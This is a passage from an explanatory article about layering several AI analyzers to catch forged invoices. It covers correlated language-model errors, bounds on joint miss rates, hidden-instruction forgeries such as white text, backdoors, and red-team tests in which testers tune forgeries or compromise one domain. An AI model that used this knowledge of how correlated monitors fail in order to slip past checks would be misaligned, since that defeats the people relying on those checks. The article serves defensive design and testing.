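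These percentages cover only questions that both models got wrong, so they are not joint miss rates. The invoice company mainly needs to know how often one analyzer catches what another misses, and the measure excludes those cases. Also, two analyzers that both miss a forgery must give the same wrong answer, "trusted". The study makes a high joint miss rate more plausible but doesn't measure it.

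A hiring simulation in the same paper comes closer. The researchers had 20 language models rate résumés against job descriptions, and imagined employers who each interviewed the top quarter of applicants. With 20 employers that each used a randomly chosen model, about 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere. If the employers had ranked applicants at random, the figure would have been 0.75²⁰, or 0.3%. Some of this agreement must be correct, since weak applicants deserve rejection everywhere, and some arose because employers happened to use the same model. Still, multiplying the separate rejection rates would have underestimated the share of applicants rejected by every employer by a factor of about 60.

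Kim and colleagues also cite concurrent work by Goel and colleagues, who used a different measure and found that more capable models make more similar mistakes. These results are all for models from 2025 or earlier, so the exact figures may not hold for current ones, but the trend gives little reason to expect that newer models have become more independent.

### Limits that hold without independence

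If the company knows only each analyzer's miss rate, it can still calculate a worst case. All the analyzers can't miss a forgery more often than the best of them does, so

*P*(all miss) ≤ min(*p*₁, *p*₂, …, *pₙ*)

where *pᵢ* is the miss rate of analyzer *i*. Three analyzers with miss rates of 5% could therefore miss up to 5% together, which is 400 times the figure for independent misses. The limit applies when one analyzer's misses lie entirely within those of the others, as the 37 straight-line failures did within the 231.

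Majority vote has a higher limit. A forgery gets past the vote only if at least two analyzers miss it. For every 100 forgeries, the three analyzers make 15 misses between them, enough to let through at most 7.5. The vote reaches this limit if the misses always come in pairs and the pair varies among the three analyzers. So even if nobody has compromised anything, the company can conclude from the individual rates only that majority vote lets through no more than 7.5%, which is worse than one analyzer alone.

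The effect of shared failures is reversed when components do different jobs and all of them have to succeed. Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, propose such a design for AI agents, including robots. One layer checks the agent's plan against the user's wishes and the applicable rules, another checks that the surroundings are ones in which the agent may act, and another controls its movements. If the layers work with probabilities *p*ᵤ, *p*ₒ and *p*ꜰ, then

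*P*(safe) ≥ max(0, *p*ᵤ + *p*ₒ + *p*ꜰ − 2)

This bound also holds without assuming independence. It adds the failure probabilities, as if no two layers ever failed at the same time. With a 5% failure rate in each part, the two arrangements compare as follows.

| How the failures overlap | Three layers that must all work: chance of failure | Three analyzers, any one may block: chance of a miss |
|---|---|---|
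| Never | 15% | 0% |
| As often as independence predicts | 14.3% | 0.0125% |
| Always | 5% | 5% |

If several layers use the same language model, they will tend to fail together. Bensalem and colleagues note that their bounds then remain valid but may be too pessimistic. This reassurance does not apply to the invoice analyzers, because the same overlap makes assuming independence too optimistic.

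### How to separate the analyzers

Bensalem and colleagues suggest using a different language model for each analyzer, but they expect some correlation to remain because leading models share much of their pretraining data and would all be judging the same plan. They also suggest basing one layer of their own design on a mathematical model of the robot's motion, which shares no parameters with the language model.

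Engineers call a more general version of this *functional diversity*. Littlewood and colleagues give the example of aircraft instruments that estimate speed or altitude from different physical principles. Similarly, according to *Choosing Effective Methods for Design Diversity* by Popov, Strigini and Romanovsky, nuclear plants commonly have several protection channels, each of which takes in its own plant data and can trigger a shutdown.

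The invoice company could combine three different kinds of checks. A language model would read the text for hidden instructions. Ordinary code would compare the account number, amount and order number with the company's own records. A model from another developer would examine an image of the page that separate software made from the original email. Hidden white text would appear in the text layer but not in the image, so a disagreement between the two models' readings would itself be suspicious.

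These checks also have separate weaknesses. A backdoor in the language model wouldn't let an attacker control the code that compares account numbers. But each check covers only some kinds of forgery, so the company can't assume that all three cover every threat. A check for hidden instructions, even if it worked perfectly, would miss an inflated invoice from a genuine supplier.

The company should give each analyzer its own administrator, password and update schedule to reduce the risk that several are compromised together. If one analyzer receives new versions a week after the others, a malicious release is less likely to reach all of them before someone notices, but urgent fixes also reach that analyzer later. Separate hosts help if different people run them, but two virtual machines in the same cloud account remain in one trust domain.

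### How to test the separation

To test for shared errors, the company should run all the analyzers on the same forgeries and count the joint misses. If two analyzers each miss 5% of forgeries independently, both will miss about 25 out of 10,000, give or take about five. If the hardest tenth of the forgeries causes all the misses, as in the earlier example, both will miss about 250, and the company can reject independence as confidently as Knight and Leveson did.

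The correct labels for this test have to come from people or reliable records. Kim and colleagues found that a language model used as a judge overestimates the accuracy of models weaker than itself, because it marks a wrong answer as right whenever it would have made the same mistake. A test set labeled by such a model would hide the errors the company was looking for.

Confirming a very low joint miss rate takes far more data than disproving independence. Littlewood and colleagues calculate that about 4,600 trials without a failure are needed for 99% confidence that the failure rate is at most 1 in 1,000. By the same calculation, confirming a joint miss rate of 0.0125% would take about 37,000 forgeries with no joint misses. A company that receives ten forgeries a month would need about three centuries to receive that many. It can construct test forgeries instead, but then the result depends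 on how closely they resemble real ones. Butler and Finelli conclude in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that, for systems on which lives depend, experiments can't justify assuming independence at all.

Random samples are also weak evidence about how the analyzers would do against a forger who searches for hard cases. The company could have testers adjust forgeries until one analyzer accepts them, then count how many also get past the others. A high count would mean that a forger can defeat several analyzers by defeating one.

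To test for joint compromise, the company can instead give a tester one password, one vendor's update rights or control of one input feed, and ask the tester to get a harmless test forgery approved. If the tester succeeds, compromising that one domain is enough to defeat the whole arrangement. If the tester fails, that is weaker evidence that the arrangement is safe from such a compromise, because the tester may have overlooked a route. Wu and colleagues likewise don't claim that their method will find every hidden power.

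### What separation costs

Every additional analyzer needs its own computing power, maintenance and tests. Writing several versions of a program used to cost several times as much as writing one. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports that language models have made this much cheaper and that people are experimenting with it again. But if the same language model writes all the versions, it may put the same mistakes into them.

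Keeping teams apart also has a drawback. Airbus used separately developed software in its A320, A330 and A340 aircraft, though their certification did not depend on it. Boeing decided against this for the 777 because, as Littlewood and colleagues explain, it would have restricted the communication between software and system engineers that helps them find errors in the requirements. The invoice company faces a smaller version of this problem. If its vendors can't discuss what counts as an "instruction to the agent", each may interpret the contract differently, or all may follow the same mistaken wording.

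The company may also have to accept a less accurate second analyzer to get a more independent one. Suppose the first analyzer misses 5% of forgeries. If the second also misses 5% overall, but misses half of those the first missed, 2.5% of forgeries get past both. If the second misses 10% overall, but only a fifth of those the first missed, 1% get past both. Choosing the second analyzer by its individual miss rate would therefore give the company the worse pair.

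For that reason, the comparison with the company's own records is probably the best addition to a single language-model analyzer. It costs almost nothing to run and shares no weights, training data or model vendor with that analyzer. But it depends on the records being accurate, so the people who can change them should not also administer the language model.
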